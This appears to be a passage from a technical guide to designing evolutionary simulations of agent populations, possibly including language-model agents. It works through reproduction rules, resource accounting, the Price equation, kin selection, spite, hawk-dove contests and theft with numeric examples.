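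A fixed limit on population size can keep other variants from spreading once one variant fills it. In *Polyworld Movies*, a page of annotated recordings, Yaeger describes creatures that simply ran around the edge of the world and multiplied until they reached the limit, after which creatures with other habits could no longer reproduce. At a carrying capacity, by contrast, a better variant can still increase at the expense of the others.

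### Threshold births without resets

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, used a threshold rule at a much larger scale. They placed 330 agents, each with a small neural network, on a grid of 400 by 200 cells where food grows back mainly next to other food. The world ran for a million steps without a reset, so each generation inherited the environment its ancestors had left.

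An agent is born with 3 units of energy, the most it can hold. It loses 0.025 units at each step and gains 1 for each piece of food. If its energy stays above a minimum for 140 steps, it produces a mutated copy on its own cell and can start qualifying for another. It dies once its energy has been below the minimum for 200 steps, or when it passes the age of 650.

These numbers limit how much an agent can gain from greed. An agent can't store more than 3 units, and it can't have more than four children in a lifetime however much it eats. The threshold in the invented world sets no such limit, so an agent there that doubles its surplus doubles its births. Hamon and colleagues call their version a minimal criterion, and such a rule leaves much more room for restraint than one that rewards every extra unit.

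Their populations rose and fell with the food supply, much as predator populations do with their prey. When food was plentiful, the agents multiplied until they had eaten most of it, then their numbers fell and the food recovered. The researchers had to tune the settings to find a stable world, and three of their five runs still collapsed after several generations.

In the run the researchers analysed most closely, agents foraged in two ways. Some travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed by a patch of food and let it spread before eating from it. The researchers tested 50 agents from the end of this run, each alone, in small worlds with different amounts of food. Nine ate less readily when food was abundant than when it was scarce, meaning they spared a patch while it could still supply them. In a second run they analysed, the agents had stripped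 the map of its patches and there were hardly any such foragers.

In another test, the researchers let the agents reproduce in a world with plenty of food. Average consumption rose once the newcomers appeared, but after a while the group slowed down again and stayed near the food without eating it. Restraint is less useful when others are nearby, because a neighbour can eat what an agent saves. But the neighbours in Hamon's world are often the agent's own children, because offspring appear where their parent stands. Hamon and colleagues leave open whether this kinship explains how restraint could evolve. Overeating may also have caused the collapsed runs, in which case looking only at the surviving runs makes restraint seem more common than it was.

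### Moving a fixed population

Other designs mix these rules. In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018), earnings determine where a population grows while its total size stays fixed. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes make populations grow. The agents belong to "species", and all members of a species share one neural network. The species live on "islands", which are separate copies of the same game. If a species earns well on an island, more of its members play there in the next episode.

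Let μ(i) be the share of a species that the algorithm sends to island i, and φ(i) the species' average earnings there. The algorithm keeps a weight w(i) for each island and computes the shares from the weights:

μ(i) = e^w(i) / Σ e^w(j)

After each episode, the weights change. Written out for a single island, the change is

Δw(i) = α · μ(i) · [g(i) − ḡ], where g(i) = φ(i) − η · log μ(i)

ḡ is the average of g over all islands, weighted by the species' share on each, and α sets the speed of change. The η term gives a bonus to islands where the species is rare, which keeps a few members even on poor islands. Apart from that bonus, a species grows on an island only if it earns more there than its average across islands. If it doubled its earnings on every island, its total numbers would stay the same.

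Leibo and colleagues call this restriction "conservation of compute" and compare the scheme to migration. Their experiments always had 960 individuals, and with four species each always had 240. Because these numbers are fixed, the scheme can't show whether a selfish species would replace a generous one. A species that robbed its neighbours might crowd onto the islands where its victims lived, but every species would still have 240 members. A successful member also doesn't pass on its own variant, since all members of a species train the same network.

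The results do show how population growth changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In one game, agents swim as larvae and then settle as clams, which feed for the rest of the episode but cannot move. Settling at once brings a modest reward, but much richer feeding grounds lie more than ten steps away. Agents trained alone always settled too early, and adding a reward for curiosity didn't reliably help. On crowded islands, clams whose shells touched got no food, so the agents had to spread out, which led them to the richer grounds. Species trained with changing population sizes then found those grounds consistently even when playing alone, while species trained in fixed groups of 32 did so less consistently and seemed more likely to forget them.

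### Letting the environment choose the candidates

MONEE is a method for evolving the controllers of robot swarms in which the environment and the experimenter influence selection separately. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) tests it on 100 simulated robots. Each robot moves around an arena for about 2,000 steps and then stops for 200 steps as an "egg". Any active robot that passes close enough sends the egg its genome, the set of numbers that controls its behaviour. Robots also receive a credit for each coloured puck they collect. After the 200 steps, the egg ranks the genomes it has received by their credits, chooses one, favouring high ranks, and restarts with a mutated version of it.

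A robot that hardly moves meets few eggs, so it has little chance of offspring however many credits it has. Among the robots that do reach an egg, credits determine whose genome is used. In a control version, each egg used a random genome from those it had received. Robots in that version spread their genomes about as well but collected far fewer pucks, so the credits were responsible for the additional collecting.

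Haasdijk and colleagues also gave the credits an exchange rate, so that credits for one colour of puck counted for more when the received genomes held fewer of them. This made little difference until the researchers slowed down any robot that collected both colours. Most populations then collected almost only one colour without the exchange rate, but roughly equal amounts of both with it. The exchange rate failed when the pressure to specialise was very strong.

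The researchers added a small random number to each robot's lifetime so that the robots wouldn't all become eggs at once. Staggered starting balances serve the same purpose but give some agents more resources than others.

### Who pays for a birth

When Noskov, Haasdijk and colleagues introduced MONEE, they described it as using parental investment. Haasdijk and colleagues later pointed out that the parent doesn't invest anything, because it keeps its credits and the egg receives a copy of the count. Copying is harmless in MONEE because credits only influence the choice of a parent and can't keep a robot alive. But if a child can spend what it receives, copying a balance creates resources.

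An experimenter can check for this with a ledger. If a parent pays p for a birth and the child receives c, then over one round

new total = old total + inflow − upkeep paid + (c − p) × births

In the invented world, p and c are both 50, so each birth only transfers the resource from parent to child. If p is larger, each birth destroys some of the resource. If c is larger, each birth creates some. An experiment on parental feeding, discussed in the section "When helping others pays", takes 30 units from the parent and gives the child 65, so each birth adds 35 units to the world. Hamon and colleagues give each newborn the full 3 units of energy and do not mention taking any from the parent.

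In early versions of Yaeger's Polyworld, parents contributed no energy to their offspring, and the program gave each newborn a good supply. Creatures turned into food when they died, so children became a source of energy for whoever killed and ate them. For a while, Yaeger recalls, the only populations he got were "indolent cannibals", as he called them, which stayed in one place, mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead. He then made parents give part of their own energy to each child. After that he still saw clusters of creatures, but never the static colonies.

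Such colonies still formed when Yaeger removed the food that dead creatures normally left behind, and he concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by. Free energy made the colonies much more common, but the popular account, in which the creatures bred in order to eat their young, overstates its role.

In the invented world, free births could distort the results if a parent can seize its child's balance. With p and c at 50, a parent with 100 credits pays 50, takes the 50 back and gains nothing. If the birth is free, the parent keeps its 100, takes the child's 50 and holds 150. It can repeat this to gain 50 credits every round without working. A researcher might report that the agents had evolved to prey on their children, even though the accounting would have let any variant that found the loophole prosper.

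Free births distort the results even if no agent takes anything. If all 20 agents start with 50 credits, they have their children in round 10 as before, but the parents keep their 100 credits. All 40 agents then lose 2.5 credits a round. In round 30 the children die, and the 20 parents have 50 credits each, as they did at the start. The cycle repeats every 30 rounds, and no child lives long enough to reproduce.

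Unintended sources of energy are a familiar problem in simulated evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how Karl Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts because errors in the simulated physics propelled them at unrealistic speeds. In later work by another group, soft robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulator calculate their movements in coarser time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them up and along. In both cases the researchers had to repair the simulator before they could study movement. A birth that creates resources is easier to detect, because the resource totals before and after it don't match.

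The amount of resources needed to reproduce is a selection pressure. Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023), in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, simulated agents that had to gather enough resources to replicate. Some changed only by mutation, while others also learned during their lives and passed on what they had learned. The learners' advantage shrank as the resources they needed to replicate increased relative to the other agents. Agents whose prompts record their own experience resemble these learners. If an experimenter requires more resources to reproduce agents with longer prompts, those with long memories will need more for each child, and the population may evolve towards short prompts for that reason alone.

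### Inherited wealth and luck

Even with honest accounting, the number of offspring isn't a fair measure of behaviour. In the staggered version of the invented world, all 20 agents behave identically. But by round 20, the ten that started with 51 credits or more have each had a child, and the ten that started with 49 or less have had none. Suppose the experimenter had given the richer ten a selfish prompt and the poorer ten a generous one. The selfish variant would have grown from 10 agents to 20 while the generous one stayed at 10, even though no agent had acted selfishly.

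Inheritance can carry such an accident through several generations. A child that starts with 80 credits instead of 50 reaches the threshold in four rounds instead of ten. If rich parents give more to their children, a lucky founder's descendants keep reproducing faster, even though nothing in their prompts makes them better at earning. Wealth then passes down through families much as a trait does, and an experimenter who sees one family spread may attribute this to its behaviour when the cause was its inherited credits.

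Designers still have reasons to let richer parents give their children more. In Polyworld, a gene sets the fraction of its energy that a parent gives to each child, so evolution can favor either many poor children or a few rich ones. For a first experiment on selfishness, a fixed gift such as the 50 credits is simpler. It stops a parent's lucky advantage from passing to the child, though the parent still benefits. A parent that had 130 credits keeps 80 after a birth and can have its next child sooner.

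An agent that dies of old age may leave money behind, and the experimenter has to decide what happens to it. If the money goes to the agent's children, wealth again passes down family lines. If the system destroys it, the population loses resources that the carrying-capacity formula assumes agents can spend. If the system adds it to the next round's inflow, every surviving agent gains from the death, whoever caused it.

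Random assignment deals with most of the remaining luck. The experimenter first lists the staggered balances, gives each variant the same set, and then repeats the run with new random assignments. Random lifetimes, as in MONEE, are another way to avoid the synchronised collapse. They also give some agents more time to reproduce than others, so the experimenter should draw them independently of the variants too.

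## Zero-sum and positive-sum rules for income and births

Once an experimenter has balanced wealth and luck between the variants, differences in offspring come from what the agents do and what the rules let them do to each other. A world is zero-sum if one agent's gain always equals the others' loss, and positive-sum if some joint behaviour raises the total to be shared. The same world can be zero-sum in one respect and positive-sum in another, so a designer has to consider exchanges between agents, the total inflow of resources, and the number of births separately.

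### Exchanges, inflow and births

A gift or theft is zero-sum in credits, because one balance rises by exactly as much as the other falls. A purchase can leave both sides better off. Suppose one agent has already solved a problem that a second agent would need 40 credits' worth of tokens to solve. If the second agent buys the answer for 10 credits, it saves 30 and the seller gains 10. An interaction can also shrink the total, as when a thief spends 5 credits on a message that tricks its victim out of 10.

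A transfer can be zero-sum in resources without being zero-sum in offspring, because a meal can save a starving infant but make little difference to a well-fed adult. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, simulated agents that could pass one meal's worth of energy to an agent beside them. The giver lost as much energy as the receiver gained, but parents still evolved to feed their offspring in worlds where the young had trouble surviving alone.

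Income is zero-sum if agents can't change the total inflow. In the invented world, 300 credits enter each round whatever the agents do, so a larger share for one agent leaves less for the rest. Income is positive-sum if agents can raise the inflow, for example by building a tool that doubles what everyone earns. Some foragers in Hamon and colleagues' study raised it by letting a patch of food spread.

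Births are zero-sum if the population size is fixed, even when income is positive-sum. Suppose the 20 agents build the tool together and their income rises from 15 credits each to 30. If the experimenter continues to make exactly 20 copies per generation, the average agent still has one child, and each additional child for one agent means one fewer among the others.

Births can also become zero-sum without such a limit. The invented world can support 30 agents, and once it holds that many, a lasting increase in one family means fewer agents in the others.

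| World | Exchanges between agents | Inflow | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues' market | None | Grows with every answer, at no one's expense | Zero-sum, with 20 places |
| Hamon and colleagues' foragers | None | Grows if agents let food spread | Rise and fall with the food supply |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues' feeders | Feeding, zero-sum in energy | Food appears on empty cells at a constant rate | Open until there are 2,500 agents |
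| The invented world | None so far | Fixed at 300 credits a round | Open below 30 agents, zero-sum at 30 |

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

An extra 15 credits for everyone might seem to ease the competition. Whether it does depends on the reproduction rule, and the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, makes the comparison exact. In its simple form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(W, z) / W̄

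Here z is the value of some trait in each agent, W is the number of offspring the agent leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(W, z) is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative when they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by W̄ accounts for growth or decline in the population. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* derives this step from individual births and deaths.

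For example, suppose that ten of 20 agents share their earnings (z = 1) and ten do not (z = 0), and that each sharer leaves two offspring (W = 2) while each of the others leaves three (W = 3). The average of z is 0.5 and the average of W is 2.5. The covariance is the average of W times z minus the product of the two averages, or 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The change in the average of z is therefore −0.25 / 2.5 = −0.1. The next generation has 20 sharers among 50 agents, or 40% instead of 50%.

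The simple form assumes that offspring have the same trait as their parents. The full equation, derived step by step in *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020), adds a term for differences between parents and offspring. This term is needed for experiments in which a language model rewrites the prompts. If the model dropped the instruction to share from one in ten of the sharers' copies, that change, rather than selection, would lower the proportion of sharers by a further 4 percentage points, to 36%.

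The Price equation follows from definitions, so it holds for any population and can't predict what agents will do. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game needs to hear exactly that. A designer needs to find out whether a rule makes a trait covary with the number of offspring, because otherwise the rule does not select for or against that trait.

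Suppose one of the 20 agents in the invented world earns 16 credits a round and saves 6, while the others earn 15 and save 5, and the experimenter then adds 15 credits to everyone's income. If the experimenter copies the four richest agents, the bonus doesn't change which agents are copied, because it raises every balance equally.

The bonus does matter under threshold births. A child takes 50 credits, so over 50 rounds at these incomes an ordinary agent saves enough for five children and the better earner enough for six. With the bonus, they save enough for 20 and 21, and the better earner's advantage in net saving falls from 20% to 5%. The better earner has one more child than the others in both cases, so the covariance between earning more and leaving children stays at 0.0475. But the average number of children rises from 5.05 to 20.05, and the change in the trait shrinks accordingly.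 Leaving aside the children's own births, the better earner produces 5.9% of the newborns without the bonus and 5.2% with it, compared with 5% if it had no advantage. Both advantages shrink a little further if the experimenter also counts each surviving parent as one of its own offspring, as in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*.

The bonus weakens selection per generation, but not per round. Agents reach the threshold four times as fast with the bonus, but the better earner can have one extra child every 50 rounds with or without it. Experimenters comparing a rich world with a poor one would find weaker selection in the rich one after ten generations, but might find no difference after 500 rounds.

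The abundance is also temporary if the experimenter supplies the bonus by doubling the inflow to 600 credits. The carrying capacity rises from 30 agents to 60, and once the population reaches 60, the average agent has no surplus. If every agent instead receives 15 extra credits regardless of population size, income never falls to the level of upkeep. The population then grows until the experimenter limits it, which makes births zero-sum.

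### Help and harm in a population of fixed size

An equal rise in income for everyone gives no variant an advantage, but help benefits particular agents at the expense of others. In a simple model of helping, a population of N agents is well mixed, so each agent is equally likely to deal with any other. The experimenter always refills the population to N and chooses parents in proportion to their payoff, the credits they end up with. A helper pays c credits and gives b credits to another agent chosen at random.

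The helper's own payoff changes by −c, and each of the other N − 1 agents can expect b/(N − 1). The helper's payoff relative to theirs therefore changes by

−c − b/(N − 1)

Both terms count against the helper, so selection never favours this kind of help, however large b is. A larger benefit leaves the helper worse off, because it goes to agents competing for the same births. The same is true with many helpers, since each receives help from all the helpers except itself.

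Suppose there are 20 agents, and helping costs 1 credit and gives the recipient 19. If everyone helps, every agent ends up 18 credits better off. If one agent stops helping, it can expect 19 credits from the others and pays nothing, while each helper receives 18 on average and pays 1. The agent that stopped finishes 2 credits ahead and leaves more copies. Positive-sum income therefore lets agents gain from cooperating, but it does not select for cooperation. Selection favours cooperation only if something directs the benefits towards other helpers, as the section "When helping others pays" explains.

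Helpers' share of the population still shrinks when the limit on births is lifted, because agents that don't help save more credits. Each helper then loses only the children it could have had with the c credits it gave away, since the recipient's extra child no longer takes a place from the helper's own.

But abundance can slow the loss of helpers. In *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria*, Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) expected cooperation to evolve more readily when resources are plentiful, because cooperating is then less of a burden. In the invented world, an agent that gives away one credit a round loses a fifth of its saving if it would otherwise save 5 credits a round, but a twentieth if it would otherwise save 20.

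Harm reverses the sign of the second term. An agent that pays c to destroy d credits belonging to a random other agent changes its relative payoff by −c + d/(N − 1), so selection favours the harm if

d > (N − 1)c

With 20 agents, the damage has to exceed 19 times the cost for harming others to increase an agent's expected share of offspring. With five agents, it has to exceed only four times the cost. Suppose each agent has a payoff of 5 credits and one pays 0.1 to destroy 2.5 of the others' credits. Among 20 agents, it keeps 4.9 while the others average 4.87, so it can expect about 0.6% more offspring than the average agent, a difference that chance would easily hide. Among five agents, the others average about 4.4, and the harmful agent can expect 9% more offspring than average. The harmful variant keeps its advantage as it spreads. If all five agents adopt it, each loses 2.6 of its 5 credits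 and still has one child on average.

Both results go back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, holds that selection favours a helpful act when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the actor and the recipient. In 1970 he suggested measuring relatedness against the whole population, including the actor itself. Any other agent is then slightly less similar to the actor than the population average, and its relatedness is −1/(N − 1). Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, put this value into the rule for harmful acts, which gives the condition for harm above. The negative r also rules out unconditional help, because it makes rb negative.

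Several theorists had called such harm spiteful, meaning that it lowers the fitness of both the actor and the victim. Patel and colleagues argue that it is selfish, because harming others frees places that the actor's offspring can fill. The actor loses c but has more surviving offspring than it otherwise would.

In a large population, most of that gain goes to others. Suppose the invented world is at its carrying capacity and one of its 30 agents pays to have another removed. The victim's 10 credits a round now go to the 29 survivors, about 0.34 each, so the agent that paid gets no more than the 28 that did nothing. Ecologists call competition spread over many rivals "diffuse competition," and *Suppression force-fields and diffuse competition* describes how it dilutes the benefit of striking first.

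Zero-sum births do not produce selfishness unless some action lets one agent gain at another's cost. Births were zero-sum in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, but the rules gave agents no way to harm each other, so d was always zero.

The Energy Society of Hansen and colleagues did let agents harm each other by sabotaging jobs, which used 10 energy. Suppose it had also had births, with five places filled in proportion to the agents' energy. An agent that sabotaged a job instead of working for a net gain of 190 energy would end up with 200 less. The other four would have to lose more than 800 between them for sabotage to raise that agent's expected share of the births, and 800 was the reward for the most valuable job. Staying idle also used 10 energy, however, so an agent that would otherwise have been idle would give up nothing by sabotaging a job, and any loss to the others would raise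 its expected share.

### Who competes with whom

The N in these conditions is the number of agents competing for the same births, which can be much smaller than the population. Suppose the 20 agents have 5 credits each and work in four groups of five, and one agent pays 0.1 credits to destroy 1 of a groupmate's credits. If the experimenter makes five copies from each group, the harmful agent competes only with its four groupmates. It has 4.9 credits left and they average 4.75, so the harmful variant spreads. If the experimenter instead chooses parents for all 20 copies from the whole population, the other 19 agents average about 4.95 credits, and the harmful agent is at a disadvantage.

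Biologists call this difference the scale of competition. In simulations in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, individuals evolved to interfere more with rivals when more of the competition was local. In *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), Gardner and West show that local competition favours spite and can reduce or remove selection for altruism between relatives.

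Agents born near their parents live among copies of themselves, so helping a neighbour often benefits the helper's own variant. *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (Frank, 2013) describes relatedness as a measure of how far recipients share the actor's difference from the population average. Suppose that 10% of all agents carry an instruction to share, but 55% of the agents that sharers help carry it. Relatedness is then (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. Common descent usually causes this pattern, but Hamilton pointed out that altruists who recognised and joined one another would also produce it.

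Experiments with bacteria show how strongly relatedness can matter. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases molecules called siderophores that collect scarce iron, which neighbouring cells can then use. According to *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, strains that made siderophores outcompeted strains that didn't when a single clone had founded each subpopulation, but lost to them when several clones had founded each one.

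Relatedness favours help less if the relatives are also rivals. Let a be the share of competition that takes place among interacting neighbours. A helpful act takes c from the helper's variant and returns rb through neighbours that carry the same variant. It also adds b − c to the group's offspring, and these need places. A share a of them displace offspring of the group itself, of which a fraction r carry the helper's variant. Selection favours the act if

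rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0

which rearranges to

b · r(1 − a)/(1 − ar) > c

Levin and West (2017) reached the same condition in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, which models cooperation among life's earliest self-copying molecules. The fraction r(1 − a)/(1 − ar) replaces r in Hamilton's rule and can be called effective relatedness. Other work, such as *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, uses the term "scaled relatedness" for a coefficient that weighs the same two effects. The table gives the value that b must exceed when c is 1.

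| Relatedness | No local competition (a = 0) | Half local (a = 0.5) | Mostly local (a = 0.9) | All local (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 4 | 7 | 31 | Never enough |
| r = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Never enough |
| r = 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Never enough |

The formula agrees with a principle from the biologist David Queller's *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994). He argued that Hamilton's rule still holds among competing neighbours if relatedness is measured against the local agents they compete with. A share a of the helper's competitors are neighbours with relatedness r, and the rest are unrelated, so the average competitor has relatedness ar. The recipient's relatedness exceeds that average by r − ar, and the most it could exceed it by is 1 − ar. The effective relatedness is therefore (r − ar) / (1 − ar), the same fraction as in the formula. The principle also reproduces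 Hamilton's result for a well-mixed population, where the recipient's similarity to the actor is 0 and the average competitor's, counting the actor itself, is 1/N. The effective relatedness is then (0 − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N), or −1/(N − 1).

An experimenter can't always set r and a separately, because placing offspring near their parents raises both. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, recounts the mathematical biologist Peter Taylor's 1992 result that in standard models the two effects cancel at every rate of dispersal.

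A simple version of the model has many groups of five, and each offspring leaves for another group with probability m. Two offspring of the same group compete at home only if both stay, which has probability a = (1 − m)². Relatedness within a group, r, counting the helper as a member, settles at 1/(5 − 4a). If half the offspring leave, r and a are both 0.25. If only a tenth leave, r rises to 0.57, but a rises to 0.81. The effective relatedness is 0.2 in both cases, the same as when all the offspring leave. This is the helper's own fifth of a benefit spread over the whole group, so keeping families together does not raise it.

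Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, dispute that the cancelling is exact even in this kind of model. For an experimenter, the safe assumption is that keeping offspring near their parents alone will not favour help.

Patel and colleagues found the same cancelling when they re-analysed an older model in which animals that claim more territory leave less for their neighbours. The territory size that evolves is 1/(kN), where k is the fertility an animal gives up for each extra unit of territory and N is the total population size. When k is 0.05, animals evolve to claim 1 unit in a population of 20 and 4 units in a population of five. The proportion of offspring that leave their group does not affect this size, because limited dispersal makes neighbours both more closely related and more likely to compete with each other.

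The order of births and deaths can prevent this cancelling. For example, 20 agents might sit in a ring, each able to help its two neighbours. Under a birth–death rule, the experimenter picks a parent from the whole ring in proportion to payoff, and its child replaces one of its neighbours. Under a death–birth rule, a random agent dies and its two neighbours compete to fill the gap. Grafen and Archetti note that the death–birth rule is conducive to altruism between neighbours and the birth–death rule is not. Under birth–death, a neighbour that receives help is more likely to have a child, and half of its children replace the helper. Under death–birth, an agent competes for a gap with the agent two places away, which receives none of its help.

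To measure the effect of the scale of competition, an experimenter can keep the groups, tasks and income the same in two sets of runs and change only how births are allotted. In one set, each group receives a fixed number of copies, and in the other, all the groups compete for a shared pool of copies. Each group needs a mixture of variants at the start. If every group contained only one variant and always received five copies, no variant's share could change, whatever the agents did.

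## When taking from others pays

An agent that pays to destroy a rival's credits shares the benefit with every other competitor, so in a large population it rarely comes out ahead. Taking is more attractive because the taker keeps most of the gain. An agent can take by winning something that only one agent can have, such as a job or a vacant place, or by moving credits out of another agent's balance. Whether either behavior spreads depends largely on the fees for trying and the penalties for failing.

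### Fighting over a prize

In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns its unprotected side towards them. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, showed that such restraint, which biologists used to explain as good for the species, can also benefit the individual. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare mutant can outdo once most of the population uses it.

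Their simulation had five strategies, but the best-known model of this kind has only two. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* describes it as Maynard Smith's simplest model of fighting. A hawk fights dangerously, while a dove fights only for show and retreats from a hawk. When two hawks fight, each wins half the time. Two doves settle harmlessly, and each gets half the prize on average. The table uses the payoffs from Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, with a prize (V) of 10 credits and a loss (C) of 40 credits for the loser of a real fight.

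| Average payoff | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −15 | V = 10 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 5 |

If a share p of the population is hawks, a hawk averages 10 − 25p credits per contest and a dove averages 5 − 5p. These are equal at p = 0.25. Below that share, hawks earn more than doves and become more common, and above it they earn less and become rarer. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C, the value of the prize divided by the cost of losing a fight. If V is greater than C, hawks earn more in any mixture, and eventually every agent fights.

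The 25% applies to a large population. With 20 agents, the balance point is six hawks, or 30%. An agent can't meet itself, so at that point each hawk has five hawks among its 19 possible opponents, while each dove has six.

A stable mixture can still be wasteful. With 25% hawks, each agent averages 3.75 credits per contest, compared with 5 if all were doves. Fights destroy V/C of the prize money, here a quarter. If the invented world handed out all 300 of its credits each round as such prizes, fights would destroy 75 of them, and the carrying capacity would fall from 30 agents to about 22.

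### Agents with little to lose

The model treats a loss of 40 credits as equally bad for every agent, but under a threshold rule the harm depends on the agent's balance.

Suppose the invented world is overcrowded, with 40 agents that each lose 2.5 credits a round. An agent with 2 credits left will die this round unless it wins a prize. If it plays hawk, it always survives against a dove and survives half the time against another hawk. If it plays dove, it survives half the time against another dove, assuming doves draw lots for the prize, and never against a hawk. Playing hawk is therefore better against either opponent. Raising C from 40 credits to 400 would make no difference, because the agent can't lose more than it has.

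When there are only 20 agents and each saves 5 credits a round, an agent with 30 credits has much more to lose by fighting. If it lost, it would die and have no more children, which is much worse than losing 40 credits. An agent with 90 credits would survive a loss with 50, but its next child would be ten rounds away instead of two.

Maynard Smith and Price found a similar effect when they varied their payoffs. In the standard version, an animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost nothing for retreating unhurt, and hawks did badly. They noted that the hawk strategy would become the best if retreating also lost an animal 100 points. They compared this to a species in which an animal fights once in its life and all its reproduction depends on the result. An agent on the edge of bankruptcy is in much the same position, since it dies whether it retreats or loses.

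A variant that fights only when nearly bankrupt may do better than one that always fights or never does. So if attacks become more common when resources run short, aggressive variants may have spread, or agents may be no more aggressive than before but meet more situations that prompt them to attack. Experimenters can tell which happened by giving agents from the start and end of a run the same balances and opponents and comparing how often they attack.

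### Contests of endurance

In some contests, no one can be injured. Two language-model agents might argue over which of them gets a job, both paying for the tokens they write, until one gives up. Maynard Smith and Price also analysed this kind of contest. The contestant prepared to go on longer wins, and both use up resources until the loser gives up.

No fixed limit is stable. If every agent gave up after spending 6 credits, an agent that went on to 6.1 would win every time. The stable solution is to choose a limit x at random, with probability density

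p(x) = (1/V) · e^(−x/V)

For a prize of 10 credits, the average limit is also 10 credits, and 37% of limits are higher. The less persistent agent gives up after spending 5 credits on average, and by then the other agent has spent the same amount. Together they spend an average of 10 credits, the full value of the prize.

An argument with no visible aggression can therefore waste more than the hawks' fights do. Experimenters who don't want to study this waste can assign contested jobs at random. Otherwise, they should record how many tokens the losers spend, because a log of completed jobs won't include those tokens.

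### Stealing what another agent holds

Theft differs from a contest because the victim already owns the credits and may not get a chance to respond. Suppose the population has a fixed size N and births follow payoff, as in the earlier model of helping. A thief gains g credits, pays k for the attempt, and takes from a random victim that loses d. The thief's payoff relative to the average of the others changes by

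g − k + d/(N − 1)

With g = 10, k = 2, d = 15 and N = 20, the thief gains 10 − 2 + 15/19, or about 8.8 credits, relative to its competitors' average. The thief's own profit is 8 credits, and the other 0.8 comes from the victim's loss, which lowers that average. When g is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier one for pure harm, such as sabotage in the Energy Society.

In this example the thief gains 10 credits and the victim loses 15. The extra 5 might be the tokens that a deceived agent spends on reading a fraudulent message and repairing the damage. This waste slightly helps the thief. If the victim lost only 10 credits, the thief's relative advantage would be 8.5 instead of 8.8.

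Wasteful theft reduces the number of agents a world can support. If every agent in the invented world steals once a round, each gains 10 credits, spends 2 and loses an average of 15, for a net loss of 7. With 10 credits of upkeep, each agent then uses 17 a round, so the world can support 300/17, or about 17 agents, instead of 30. An agent that stopped stealing would still lose about 15 credits a round to the others and would give up the 8 it makes from stealing. So stealing can remain the better strategy for each agent even though all of them would be richer if none stole.

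Theft also spreads in the invented world, where the population isn't fixed. At the carrying capacity, honest agents save nothing, but a thief with 50 credits that saves 8 a round passes 100 in the seventh round and has a child, which inherits the habit of stealing.

The waste does affect selection if thieves rob their own relatives. Let r be the relatedness of thief and victim, and suppose agents compete for births across a large population. A theft then brings the thief's variant 8 credits and costs it 15r credits through victims that carry the same variant, so selection favors theft only when r is below 0.53. Without the waste, the threshold would be 0.8. Keeping families together can therefore discourage theft, unless the relatives also compete with each other for the same births.

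### What makes theft a losing strategy

Theft may become unprofitable if the victim can steal back on the same terms. The original thief then loses 15 credits, and the victim recovers 10 at a cost of 2. This changes the original thief's relative payoff by −15 − 8/19, or about −15.4 credits, so stealing lowers the thief's relative payoff on average if more than 57% of victims retaliate. Retaliation also earns the victim a net 8 credits, which helps retaliation spread. But the victim has to know who robbed it, so retaliation is impossible in an experiment where credits simply disappear from a balance.

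Retaliation can protect a population against attackers, but that protection can weaken. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of strategies. A Retaliator fought harmlessly unless its opponent attacked, in which case it attacked back. Among Retaliators, a hawk averaged −18.1 points, while the Retaliators averaged 29. But a strategy called Mouse, which never attacks and runs away when attacked, also averaged 29, because none of its opponents attacked first. Selection therefore doesn't stop Mice from becoming more common by chance. Once they exceed about 7% of the population, the Retaliators are replaced as the main type by a variant that occasionally tries an attack and keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't fight back.

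A population of agents might stop retaliating against theft in the same way. Once theft disappears, agents that wouldn't retaliate do as well as those that would, so retaliators can become rare and theft can become advantageous again. An experimenter who ends the run after the first peaceful period would miss this.

Retaliation also fails if the first strike does too much damage. In Maynard Smith and Price's standard simulation, each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. They noted that a 90% chance would make the hawk strategy stable, because striking first would usually settle the contest. A simulated economy has the same problem if one theft can empty an agent's balance and kill it. Capping how much an agent can steal in one round leaves the victim able to retaliate.

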